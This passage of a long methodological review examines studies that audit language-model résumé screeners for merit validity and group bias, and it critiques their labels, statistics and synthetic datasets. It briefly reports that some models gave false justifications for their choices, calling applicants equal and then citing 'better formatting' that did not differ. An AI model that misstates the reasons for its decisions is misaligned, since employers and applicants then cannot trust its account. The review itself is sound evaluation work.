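On equal pairs for software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99% of the time, GPT-5 98%, GPT-4o mini 72% and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Models generally abstained less when an award or a professional body signalled the applicant's group than when a name did. Their short justifications were sometimes false. A model might describe two applicants as equally qualified, then choose one for "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

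A low discriminant validity may reflect differences in wording between the résumés in each pair rather than bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much wording alone can matter. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five ways: as bullet points, as prose, with padding, with AI polish, and with the garbled layout that file conversion can produce. Software checked that the facts stayed the same. Six small open models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of each pair of candidates. Changing the presentation changed the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

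Those percentages overstate how often a clear judgement reversed, because Chen and Xiao also count changes from a tie to a narrow preference, and a fifth of their comparisons were between candidates of the same level. Their largest model is also very small by current standards. But Llama 3.1 8B is in both studies, and its tendency to choose between equal applicants may have more to do with phrasing than with race or sex. Castleman and colleagues' design can test this because it covers all 16 ordered combinations of the four groups, including four in which both applicants belong to the same group. If a screener chooses just as often in those four, something other than group membership is causing it to choose.

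A better sign of group bias is whether the choices favour one group. Castleman and colleagues measured this in two ways, one of which required the models to choose. In that version, white men had the lowest selection rates overall. GPT-5's selection rates barely differed between groups, but Claude Sonnet 4's did differ, even though it is a large model. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed.

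In the other version, the models could abstain. These are some of the results for pairs with one Black and one white applicant:

| Model and job | Chose Black applicant | Chose white applicant | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, nurse practitioner | 42% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini, wind turbine technician | 39% | 43% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, nurse practitioner | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, wind turbine technician | 39% | 28% | 33% |
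| GPT-5, nurse practitioner | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-5, wind turbine technician | 18% | 21% | 62% |

Most gender gaps favoured women. For wind turbine technician, GPT-4o mini chose the woman in 49% of pairs and the man in 33%. GPT-5 chose men and women equally often in all three occupations with published figures. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in at least 88% of pairs, which kept every gap to four points or less. An employer whose software has to rank every applicant would learn little from these small gaps.

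The results by race for software engineers are probably a mistake. For all nine models, the figures for Black and white applicants are identical to those for men and women, respectively. An appendix concludes from these figures that models chose white software engineers more often than Black ones, but supporting that conclusion would require corrected numbers.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that training meant to remove bias against women and Black applicants may have overcorrected, but the evidence is mixed. When only names signalled the group, models wrongly preferred an applicant to an equally qualified one at almost the same rate for every group: 10% for white men and 11% or 12% for the others. With awards and professional bodies, the rates were 14% for white men and 22% to 25% for the others. Nearly all of the gap therefore appears when the signal is an extra line on the résumé, and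 those lines differ in more than race and sex. The white man's award comes from a "European Men's Professional Association", and the Black man's from a "National Association of Black Professionals", which is much more like a real organisation. A model may have rated the white man's award lower because it was unusual or less impressive, rather than because of his race.

Group results for unequal pairs are even harder to interpret. The researchers' formula gives the rate at which a model overrates the weaker applicant as one minus criterion validity, and this rate averages about 0.15 across the main results. Yet the published rates by group range from 0.39 to 0.46. Either models are far less accurate when the names differ, which would be a major finding that the researchers don't claim, or the researchers calculated the two sets of figures differently.

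### Checking the planted labels

The researchers read a random sample of 80 pairs by hand, 54 of them unequal and 26 reworded. They removed the four with minor errors. They also dropped every unequal pair whose résumés differed by fewer than 120 characters, because they considered such edits trivial. These corrections changed criterion validity by 0.004 on average, and the largest change was 0.03, for GPT-4o mini.

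Four label errors in 80 pairs is 5%, so the rate among the pairs nobody read could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. That rate is too low to explain the weak models' scores, but it could matter for the best models, which fell 7 to 18 points short of a perfect score at *k* = 1. Some of their apparent errors may be cases where the label was wrong.

Two published examples of common errors suggest that the résumé labelled stronger is not always better. In the first, the stronger résumé has an extra sentence in its summary about "technical curiosity" and a passion for keeping up with new technology. Six of nine models abstained, which counts as an error, but anyone can write such a sentence, and a recruiter might well ignore it. In the second, one applicant has a computer science degree and the other lists no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The requirement was a technical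 degree "or equivalent practical experience". If the applicant without a degree has that experience, both meet the requirement, and abstaining is the right answer.

Cases like these come from the way employers write adverts, so a more careful language model would not remove them. An auditor could leave out requirements that offer an alternative and traits that an applicant can only assert. This would exclude few pairs, since 92 of the roughly 2,900 cases in the researchers' error analysis involved soft skills and 202 involved education. The reviewers had also designed the test, so their review shows that the text matched the design, but not that employers would agree with it.

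### The test on résumés from Reddit

Castleman and colleagues also tried the method on real résumés. They took ten anonymised ones that people with three to five years' experience, seeking jobs as software engineers or financial analysts, had posted on Reddit for advice. The researchers matched these with real adverts and added any missing required qualifications, changing nothing else. They then added or removed one to three qualifications, as before, and reworded the result. These applicants are semi-synthetic, meaning that the researchers changed chosen parts of a real person's résumé.

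The published results are for software engineering and average over the three values of *k*. Each cell lists the figure for fully invented résumés first, then the figure for the Reddit ones. Abstentions here are a share of all unequal pairs.

| Model | Criterion validity | Abstained on unequal pairs | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.95 → 0.82 |
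| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.37 → 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.98 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.72 → 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.18 → 0.50 |
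| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.96 → 0.98 |

Criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 between the two sets of scores. The three weakest models remained at the bottom in the same order, while Gemma dropped from second to sixth and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth to joint second. An auditor could have used the invented résumés to rule out the worst models, but not to choose among the better ones.

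The whole fall in criterion validity comes from abstentions, which rose by 0.10 on unequal pairs. The models picked the wrong applicant in about 2% of pairs on average in both tests. Abstentions on equal pairs also rose, by 0.08, so the models became more cautious overall, perhaps because one missing skill stands out less in a résumé full of other material. If a coin toss had decided every abstention, the average score on unequal pairs would have fallen by only about 0.04.

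The real text may not have caused the change. In the main test, the two résumés in an unequal pair could be almost identical apart from the planted difference, so a model could find it by comparing them line by line. In the Reddit test, the researchers reworded the résumés after editing them, which makes this comparison harder. Testing models on invented pairs reworded in the same way would distinguish the two explanations.

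The drop of 0.09 on real documents was roughly the same size as the effect of changes an employer might make without much thought. When Castleman and colleagues reworded the models' instructions by hand, keeping the meaning, average criterion validity on the invented software pairs fell by 0.06. Gemma's fell from 0.96 to 0.69, a bigger drop than on the Reddit résumés. The researchers put the typical standard deviation across three versions of the instructions at about 4 points. Switching to invented nurse practitioners, with ten adverts from other job boards, also lowered the average by 0.06.

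The résumés come from at most ten real people, who had chosen to post them for criticism and who all wanted office jobs. Making more variants of the same résumés would not help much, for the same reason that adding borrowers from the same countries did not help predict lending in a new one. The test also never compares two real people, because both résumés in a pair are made from the same original. It varies the style of the documents, but the comparison is as artificial as before.

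### Pairs that the axioms cannot rank

Two real applicants rarely differ this neatly. If an advert lists ten relevant qualifications, and each applicant has each one independently with probability ½, there is a ¼ chance for each qualification that *b* has it and *a* lacks it. The chance that *a* has everything *b* has is therefore (¾)¹⁰, or about 5.6%. Counting both directions, the axioms can rank or equate only about 11% of pairs. With six qualifications the figure is 34%, and with three it is 72%. Real qualifications tend to go together, which raises these shares, but they also come in degrees and kinds, which lowers them.

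Castleman and colleagues argue that their hardest pairs, those with *k* = 1, resemble the close decisions in competitive hiring. But real finalists more often each have strengths the other lacks, and a screener that always spots one missing skill could still be very bad at weighing such trade-offs.

Sood offers a rough contrast in RecruitBench, a Stanford student project with 1,594 pairs of résumés and jobs at start-ups. Professional recruiters had already screened out the obvious mismatches. The best method predicted who would progress through the interviews with an AUC of 0.685, which means it had a 68.5% chance of scoring a randomly chosen candidate who progressed above one who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The best models score much higher on invented pairs, but the scores aren't directly comparable, because interviewers make mistakes and even a perfect judge of merit would fail to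 predict some of their decisions.

The gap in the axioms also undermines an argument about longer lists. Castleman and colleagues say that a screener with valid pairwise choices can be trusted to rank a whole pool, because its preferences will form a consistent order. This is true only if the applicants can be ordered so that each has everything the one below has. Suppose *a* has only a degree, *b* only experience and *c* only a certificate. The axioms don't constrain the choice in any of the three pairs, so a screener can prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* without violating either axiom. It would get a perfect score on the test but have no top candidate.

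Castleman and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether an employer should expect a model to do better or worse on real applicants than on this test. Where they define the axioms, they call their scores "conservative estimates", which would normally mean that real performance is at least as good. After the Reddit test, they call the scores "optimistic relative to real hiring conditions". When discussing limitations, they warn that synthetic evaluations "should not be interpreted as lower bounds on real-world performance".

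For choosing among applicants who are all plausible, the test's scores are better described as optimistic than conservative. The test leaves out every comparison that requires a trade-off, its documents are clean, and the only trial with real text lowered the scores of eight of the nine models. The true shortfall is probably larger than 0.09, because the Reddit résumés kept the easy kind of comparison. The scores are conservative in other respects, since the scoring treats every abstention on an unequal pair as a failure and marks models down when a label is wrong. Many real applicants also fall short by far more than three qualifications, and a model should have little trouble rejecting them.

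## Asking recruiters and experts whether the planted order is right

Castleman and colleagues checked their résumé pairs themselves. In a merit check, auditors show the invented applications to outsiders who hire for a living and count how often they agree with the planted label. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) reports a realism check, in which 300 crowdworkers guessed whether CVs were real. This doesn't test the label, because a convincing CV can still have the wrong one.

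### Three recruiters and three résumés

For *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) wrote three fictitious résumés, each for a different job. The high-fit candidate was a senior finance manager applying to be a director of finance at PepsiCo. The moderate-fit candidate ran human resources (HR) for a 40-person shop and was applying to be an HR manager at a Fortune 500 company. The low-fit candidate was applying to be a senior vice president in American Express's fraud division, with a graphic design degree and a job managing a team of eight at a bank.

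Three recruiters, with an average of 18 years' experience, independently scored each résumé against its own job. The mean scores were 76, 55 and 33, and all three recruiters put the résumés in the intended order. Three résumés can be ordered in six ways, so the chance of all three recruiters matching the intended order at random is 1 in 216 (6³).

That rules out random ordering, which nobody would have expected from experienced recruiters anyway. The result is also very little evidence about other résumés written in the same way, because it rests on only three comparisons, all of which came out as planned. If Webster's way of writing résumés produced the wrong order in 63% of comparisons, three independent comparisons would still all come out right about 5% of the time (0.37³). Asking 30 more recruiters would make the order of these three résumés more certain, but only testing more résumés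 could lower the 63%.

The recruiters also never compared two candidates for the same job. They agreed that one person was closer to a directorship than another was to a vice-presidency, whereas a screener sorts applicants for a single vacancy.

### What Webster found about the AI tools

Webster tested 13 versions of eight chatbots, all available free in June 2025. Their makers have since replaced most of these models, so the results describe the versions available then. He made 19 copies of each résumé, 18 with different names and one with no name, and asked for a score from 1 to 100 in a new chat each time.

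To test competence, he scored each nameless résumé against all three jobs. A competent tool should score a résumé higher when it matches the job. He also invented two waiters who applied for the PepsiCo job, though neither was remotely qualified. One had an ordinary résumé, and the other had filled his with finance terms, for instance by mentioning conversations about working capital that he had overheard while making deliveries.

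| Scorer | Finance, HR and fraud résumés, own job | Matched minus mismatched | Variation explained by match (ω²) | Plain waiter → stuffed waiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 76, 55, 33 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 92, 83, 66 | 41 | 0.79 | 10 → 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95, 77, 33 | 51 | 0.71 | 10 → 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80, 81, 72 | 51 | 0.38 | 10 → 30 |
| Magistral | 92, 83, 89 | 37 | 0.07 | 10 → 90 |
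| Grok 3 | 92, 92, 92 | 5 | 0.00 | 15 → 92 |

Webster doesn't compare the recruiters with the tools, but his figures allow a rough comparison. Eight of the 13 versions ranked the three nameless résumés in the same order as the recruiters. Eleven gave the fraud candidate a score of 58 or more, while the recruiters' average was 33. Some of that gap is probably due to the tools scoring more generously in general.

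He ranks the tools by ω², the share of variation in a tool's scores that the match between résumé and job explains. This ranking is debatable because ω² also falls when scores vary for any other reason, including good ones. That is why Claude Sonnet 4 has half the ω² of GPT-4o even though it separated matched from mismatched résumés by more points. Grok 3 does badly on both measures.

The recruiters never scored the mismatched pairings, so nobody checked the planted label that this test depends on. The label is safe to trust for the HR job, where the alternatives were a financier and a fraud supervisor. It is doubtful for the fraud job, because the recruiters gave the supposed match only 33 and might have scored a senior finance manager at least as high. A tool that gave this poor match a low score would have been penalized for it.

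Grok 3 appeared almost free of bias because it gave 92 to every finance and HR résumé, whatever the name. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", because a tool that doesn't distinguish between candidates will score groups alike. The other tools showed no common direction of bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the HR résumé down by 15 points when it had a white man's name, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five groups. It also scored the fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one. These six penalties all use the same nameless baseline, so they are closer to one finding than to six. An appendix table of averages by race is unreliable because it lists identical figures for Black and Hispanic names for every tool, which the more detailed results contradict.

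### Fifteen experts and highlighted edits

Roy and colleagues ran a larger merit check on résumé pairs built with Castleman and colleagues' method. For each of 14 Indian jobs, they wrote a baseline résumé and made 14 variants of it by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. This produced 210 résumés but only 14 underlying candidates.

Fifteen experts in the relevant fields compared pairs of résumés, six for each job. Each pair had a baseline and a variant that differed by a single qualification, and the experts moved a slider towards the one they preferred. Their agreement with the planted order averaged 81% in the main text, but the appendix gives 148 of 186 judgements (79.6%). The difference may come from averaging over experts or jobs first. If the experts covered all 84 pairs evenly, each pair received about two opinions.

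The researchers report a sign test with *p* = 0.00092 but don't say what it counted. The figure equals 15/2¹⁴, the chance of at least 13 heads in 14 coin tosses. The test therefore probably counted the 14 jobs, or 14 of the 15 experts with one tie left out, and found more agreement than disagreement in 13 of them. It can't have counted the 186 judgements, because the chance of 148 successes in 186 tosses is many billions of times smaller. Counting by job or expert is a reasonable way to treat judgements that aren't independent of one another. But the test only rules out chance, and a job where 55% of judgements agreed would count the same as one where all did.

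The experts seem to have preferred the candidate with fewer qualifications in roughly a fifth of judgements. The researchers coded each answer as −1, 0 or +1, where 0 meant that the two résumés were equally good, and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.561 between the answers and the planted order. Each job had as many removals as additions. If all 38 answers that disagreed with the planted order had been ties, the correlation would have been at least 0.89. If the experts had preferred the résumé that was meant to be worse in all 38 cases, it would have been at least 0.59. The published correlation is slightly below even 0.59, so it isn't quite consistent with the count of 38, but it suggests that few of those answers were ties.

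This is surprising because the experts were not blind. The baseline was always on the left, and the researchers highlighted the edited text. Anyone who saw that a line about SQL had been removed from a software engineer's résumé could guess the expected answer. Favouring one side can't explain the agreement, since the better résumé was on the left for removals and on the right for additions. But the highlighting led experts to judge whether a line mattered rather than which applicant they would interview, and they might never have noticed that line in an ordinary résumé.

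The experts may also have agreed with one kind of edit more than the other. The pooled figure is consistent, for example, with 95% agreement on removals and only 64% on additions. In that case, an auditor could rely much more on the labels for removals than on those for additions.

### Scores, pass/fail decisions and order

The researchers ran four open-weight models on these résumés, 20 times each. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which a model's average response got worse after the researchers removed required qualifications.

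| Model | Pass/fail, one removed | Score out of 100, one removed | Pass/fail, three removed | Score out of 100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that scores generally pick up changes in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions do. The comparison somewhat favors scores, because any drop in the average score, however small, counts as picking up a missing qualification. A score that varied only at random would fall in about half the jobs, while a pass/fail decision that ignored the résumé would hardly ever change. Scores still have a clear advantage when three qualifications are missing. Their advantage is less clear when qualifications are added, because the baseline already met every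 requirement and pass/fail decisions had little room to improve.

A change in score may also have no effect on whether an applicant is shortlisted. MiniMax-M3 cut a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, yet it shortlisted every version every time. Scores also don't mean the same thing across models. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's own pass/fail decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an employer who switched models and kept the same cutoff would get a very different shortlist.

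When the models compared two résumés, their order could matter more than their merit. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. Both picked it less than half the time when it came first. The researchers infer that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but this depends on how often the models declared a tie, as the instructions allowed. With lists of four, the strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall, but its chances improved the closer it was to the end. An employer can limit the problem by running each comparison in both orders and treating contradictory answers as a tie.

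The researchers found no significant effect of caste-associated surnames on scores or shortlisting. Webster's warning applies to the pass/fail decisions, because Nemotron-3-Ultra's decisions hardly changed when an applicant lost three required qualifications. Finding no surname effect in those decisions is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

### Designing a merit check

Raters checking the planted order should not know which résumé the designer prefers. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, came closer to this. They wrote one résumé that exactly suited an HR manager's job and one that was clearly weaker, had four HR experts review them, and varied the order in which recruiters saw them. Some recruiters also saw a recommendation, and when an algorithm recommended the weaker candidate, they favoured that candidate over the suitable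 one. A recommendation can therefore reverse recruiters' preference even when experts have reviewed the planted order, so raters in a merit check should see no recommendation, and no highlighting that could act as one.

Raters can be blinded even when the applicants are real. In *A field study of the impacts of workplace diversity*, two people with HR experience rated applications without knowing which version of the experiment each applicant had seen. They believed that some applicants might be hired. Before rating, they practised on sample applications until their reliability reached 0.68.

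In *Finding the right candidate*, Fisher, Thomas and colleagues (2021) had two experts sort real résumés for research coordinator jobs by seniority, without telling them which level each person had applied for. Agreement was low on the first 50 résumés. The experts then wrote down criteria, such as which earlier jobs taught transferable skills and how to add up months of experience, and agreement rose over the following batches. Training raters on written criteria removes careless differences, but if the designer of the test writes the criteria, the raters end up confirming the designer's own rule. The employer, or experts who haven't seen the pairs, should write them.

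The check also needs control pairs that differ only in wording, to show how often raters prefer one résumé when nothing relevant has changed. If they pick the longer or smoother version 30% more often than the other, some of their agreement on the remaining pairs may come from style. Neither Webster nor Roy and colleagues report such controls.

Studies differ on whether to use a fixed number of judgements to cover more items or to collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for comparing two AI models, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than spreading fewer ratings per item over more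 items.

For a merit check, the answer depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose *K* experts judge each of *N* pairs. If all judgements are independent apart from the pair they concern, the variance of the measured agreement rate is

τ²/*N* + σ²/(*NK*)

where τ² is how much the true agreement rate varies between pairs and σ² is the noise in a single judgement. With *NK* fixed, only the first term depends on the split, and it shrinks as *N* grows. Say that 90% of labels are right and experts agree with those 85% of the time, while 10% are wrong and experts agree with those 15% of the time. Then 180 judgements on 180 pairs give a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, and 180 judgements on 18 pairs give one of 5.6.

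However, one opinion per pair isn't enough to identify which labels are wrong. An auditor who wants to repair the test could collect one or two opinions on every pair and send only the disputed pairs to more experts. The auditor should use many experts for this, because each has habits that affect every pair they judge. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took raters' habits into account, the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

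Finally, the auditor should publish how often the experts disagreed with the label and with one another, as *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) does for its three annotators. Agreement with the label 80% of the time is about as good as anyone could expect if two experts agree with each other only 80% of the time, but it suggests bad labels if they agree with each other 98% of the time.

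### When an expert disagrees

When an expert disagrees with the planted order, either the expert or the order may be wrong. Expert error is plausible because single ratings of applicants are noisy. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* estimated how much of the variation in ratings of real applicants to schools reflected the applicants rather than the raters. With one rater, the share was 0.42 for external applicants and 0.51 for internal ones. Averaging three raters raised it to 0.68 and 0.76.

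Looking at which pairs and which experts the rejections came from can help separate the two explanations. In the Indian check, experts rejected the planted order about 20% of the time. If this was all independent noise, two experts judging the same pair would both reject it in about 4% of cases, or three or four of the 84 pairs. If instead 20% of the labels were wrong and the experts never erred, both would reject the same 17 pairs. The rejections may also come from a few people. Each expert made about 12 judgements, so three who read the slider backwards could account for all 38 rejections. Roy and colleagues could test these explanations with the data they collected, but the pooled figures they published can't distinguish them.

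*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out a general version of this approach. It divides variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater, and the combination of the two. The last part matters in hiring because recruiters can disagree without either being wrong. A recruiter from a start-up may care little whether an applicant has a certificate that a hospital would require.

Asking for reasons is more direct. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. In a later round, they judged whether their own and others' explanations made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their own explanation. In such a round, an expert who had misread the slider would probably withdraw the answer. One who wrote "five years of practice makes the degree irrelevant" would probably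 stand by it, which would give the auditor grounds to change the label.

Work on other kinds of text suggests that error may explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. They disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Taste should matter less when people compare résumés that differ by one listed qualification, so the share of errors could well be higher there.

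Experts can agree and still be wrong. In the study of school applicants, ratings averaged over three raters correlated only about 0.2 with value added, an estimate of a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. A merit check can show that a planted order matches professional opinion, which is what an auditor needs to call a screener's choice unreasonable, but not that the preferred candidate would do the job better.

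Dropping the pairs on which experts persistently disagree makes the remaining labels more likely to be right, but it also makes the test easier, because it removes the choices that recruiters find hard. Auditors could publish a screener's results both with and without the disputed pairs, so that employers can see how much of its score comes from the easy ones.

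## Synthetic CVs modelled on donated ones

When a language model writes résumés to fit a job advert, nobody knows how closely they resemble those of real applicants. FINDHR, a three-year European research project on discrimination in hiring software, asked people to donate their CVs and generated artificial ones from them. Jorge Saldivar, Anna Gatzioura and Carlos Castillo describe the resulting dataset of 1,730 CVs in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*.

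The project also aimed to cover groups that auditors can rarely study. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, hiring datasets typically record gender and ethnicity but not disability, religion or sexual orientation, partly because of strict data protection law.

### The donation campaign

From June 2023 to May 2024, anyone in the European Economic Area or Switzerland who had a job or wanted one could upload one or two anonymised CVs. Donors gave their sector and experience and answered optional questions about age, gender, sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity and disability. The team recruited donors through social media, professional networks and groups that work with marginalised communities (Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo, 2025, *Data Donation*).

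The campaign collected 1,211 CVs from 1,139 submissions. Half the donors were women, 20% belonged to an ethnic minority, 17% were LGBTQ+ and 7% had a disability. Saldivar and colleagues estimate that the last three groups are over-represented compared with the European population. The sample was also unrepresentative of Europe in language and occupation, with 69% of the CVs in Spanish and far more office workers than manual workers.

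Donors described themselves, so nobody had to guess their group from a name, but the researchers still had to decide who belonged in some groups. They count 179 donors as foreign in their country of residence. In *Invisible Signals*, Buyreu Real (2025) counts 317 in a smaller set of the same CVs, probably because he included everyone who said that others sometimes perceive them as foreign.

### How the generator builds a CV

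The researchers dropped duplicate, incomplete and very long CVs, along with files their software couldn't read, which left 948. They removed personal details by hand, translated the text into English and turned each CV into a list of degrees, jobs and skills.

To protect donors, they split this information into three tables. The first has the CVs with the donors' demographic answers, but without the names of schools and employers. The second has each donor's schools, employers and skills, without the demographic answers. The third lists the schools and employers found in each group's CVs within a sector, if the group has at least five CVs. The rows of the first two tables are in random order, so nobody can match them across tables.

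The generator takes a job sector, a range of years of experience and at least one demographic attribute. In an invented example that follows the published steps, suppose the researchers ask for a woman in sales with at most four years' experience. The program first counts the donated CVs that match all three requirements, and stops if there are fewer than 20. Here there are 26, so it continues.

Next, it decides how long each section will be. For the jobs section, it looks separately at all donors in sales, all donors with that much experience and all women. It counts the jobs on each CV and fits a Weibull distribution to each of the three sets of counts. Under this distribution, the chance of a value above *x* is

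exp(−(*x*/λ)^*k*)

where λ sets the typical size and *k* the shape of the curve. The researchers chose it because it never produces a negative number and is flexible despite having only two parameters. The program draws one number from each distribution, say 2.6, 1.4 and 2.3, and combines them, for instance by taking the mean. The mean is 2.1, so the CV will have up to two jobs. The program sets the number of degrees and skills in the same way, with a limit of 12 skills.

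It then fills the sections from the 26 matching CVs. It replaces the missing schools and employers with names from the list for women in sales, and checks that the combination doesn't match or nearly match a real donor's. It also groups similar entries into clusters so that the parts of the CV fit together. In this example, it picks a business degree at random and adds no master's. For the first job, it picks 18 months as a shop assistant. It follows this with two years as an account manager from the same cluster, because that job started later and the total stays within four years. Finally, it ranks skills by how often they appear with this degree and these jobs, and takes the top seven. The finished CV combines pieces from several donors and has no name on it.

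These steps weaken some group differences that an audit might need. Suppose men's CVs list nine skills on average and women's six. Gender supplies only one of the three draws, so if the program takes their mean, synthetic men and women with the same sector and experience will differ by only one skill on average. The program also ranks skills using all donors together, so a man and a woman with the same degree and jobs get the same skills in the same order. An audit using this dataset therefore can't detect whether a screener penalises women for listing different skills from men with the same career.

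### Coherence and matching proportions

The program produced 2,218 CVs. A research assistant rated each from 1 to 5 on whether it described a plausible career in its sector, and the researchers kept the 1,730 that scored at least 4. This removed nonsensical CVs, such as one for a salesperson with a high-school diploma and expertise in schizophrenia therapies. It also removed unusual but possible careers, such as a web designer who becomes a motorcycle mechanic. Some migrants have CVs like that because they take whatever work they can get in a new country, so the filter may have removed applicants an auditor would especially want.

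The researchers then compared the synthetic and donated CVs on seven variables: sector, experience, gender, age, LGBTQ+ status, minority status and foreignness. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a category has share *p* in one dataset and *q* in the other, and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

summed over all categories. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the datasets have no category in common. The published scores run from 0.01 for gender to 0.25 for LGBTQ+ status.

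The published scores for minority status (0.04) and foreignness (0.20) appear to have been swapped. Half of the CVs generated by minority status describe minority applicants, compared with 20% of donors, which gives a divergence of 0.07. For foreignness, the shares are 12% and 16%, which gives 0.002. Some software uses natural logarithms and reports the square root of the divergence. That would give 0.23 for minority status and 0.04 for foreignness, close to the published scores in reverse.

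Even correct scores would reveal almost nothing about the text of the CVs, because the researchers gave the generator all seven variables as settings. A program that wrote gibberish would score just as well if it labelled the right share of its output as women's CVs.

Comparing one variable at a time also misses how variables are related. Suppose half of all donors are women, half work in clerical support and half in IT, and women make up 70% of the clerical workers. A synthetic dataset split evenly between the two sectors, with equal numbers of men and women in each, would score a perfect 0 on gender and on sector, even though the link between them had disappeared.

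### The realism check

In the realism check, each of the 300 crowdworkers judged ten CVs, five real and five synthetic. The researchers discarded 14 submissions as careless or too fast, which left nearly three ratings for each of 1,000 CVs. They report an accuracy of 53%, but their more detailed figures imply about 48.5%, since workers recognised real CVs 52% of the time and mistook synthetic ones for real 55% of the time. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

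The researchers also point out that almost 90% of the synthetic CVs convinced at least one rater. This is weak evidence, because if three raters tossed coins, at least one would judge a CV real 87.5% of the time.

The real CVs also looked much less authentic than the originals. Workers saw both kinds in the same plain format, without names or the original layout, and most of the real ones had been automatically translated. The check therefore suggests that lay readers find the generator's content plausible, but it does not show that the synthetic CVs resemble those employers receive.

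A recruiter who knows the sector might spot combinations that a crowdworker would miss. Ranking software might react to regularities that no human would notice, such as the limit of 12 skills. The most useful test would be to run the same ranking systems on the donated and the synthetic CVs and compare the gaps between groups. The researchers had both sets but don't report such a test. Under their ethics protocol, they must destroy the donated CVs after publishing the research, which will make the test impossible.

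### Group membership without names

Bertrand and Mullainathan signalled race through the applicant's name, but the FINDHR dataset records the applicant's group only in a data field beside the CV. The group can therefore affect a screener's decision only through the degrees, jobs, employers and skills that are more common in that group. An auditor can use the dataset to test whether a screener favours the kind of CV that men tend to have, but not whether it would treat the same CV differently with a woman's name on it.

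This only works if the text contains traces of the group. Buyreu Real looked for them in 921 of the donated CVs by training a small language model to predict each donor's group. The model could partly infer gender and perceived origin, but not religion or sexual orientation. With the full text, it correctly identified 65% of local donors and 62% of those perceived as foreign, where guessing would average 50%. Much of this accuracy came from place names. The successful results are somewhat inflated, because he ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the best result.

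If a model can't detect sexual orientation in real CVs, a screener is unlikely to detect it in synthetic ones made from them. Equal treatment of LGBTQ+ applicants in an audit using this dataset would therefore be very weak evidence of fairness.

### Adding labels of merit

No CV in the dataset has a planted merit label or a vacancy to be qualified for, so an auditor can't use the dataset to count how many qualified people a screener missed. *Shortlisted CVs* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a team that includes all three of the dataset's creators, used candidate profiles designed to vary in job-relevant skills as well as demographic cues.

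In a TU Wien thesis, *Fairness in public screening models for hiring tasks*, Loos (2026) audited XGBoost, BERT and JobBERT on the 1,730 CVs. All three models are old or small by current standards. Loos first had to add labels, and did so with a written rule that scored each applicant's qualifications without using the demographic fields. Each model was less likely to accept a qualified woman than a qualified man, with gaps in true positive rates of 27 to 46 percentage points.

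The labels did not depend on gender, so Loos attributes the gap to correlations between gender and sector. To see how this could happen, suppose the rule labels 60% of IT applicants as qualified but only 20% of clerical ones. When the rest of a CV leaves the label uncertain, a model will be right more often if it accepts IT applicants and rejects clerical ones. It will then reject more of the qualified clerical applicants, and if most of these are women, it will reject more qualified women.

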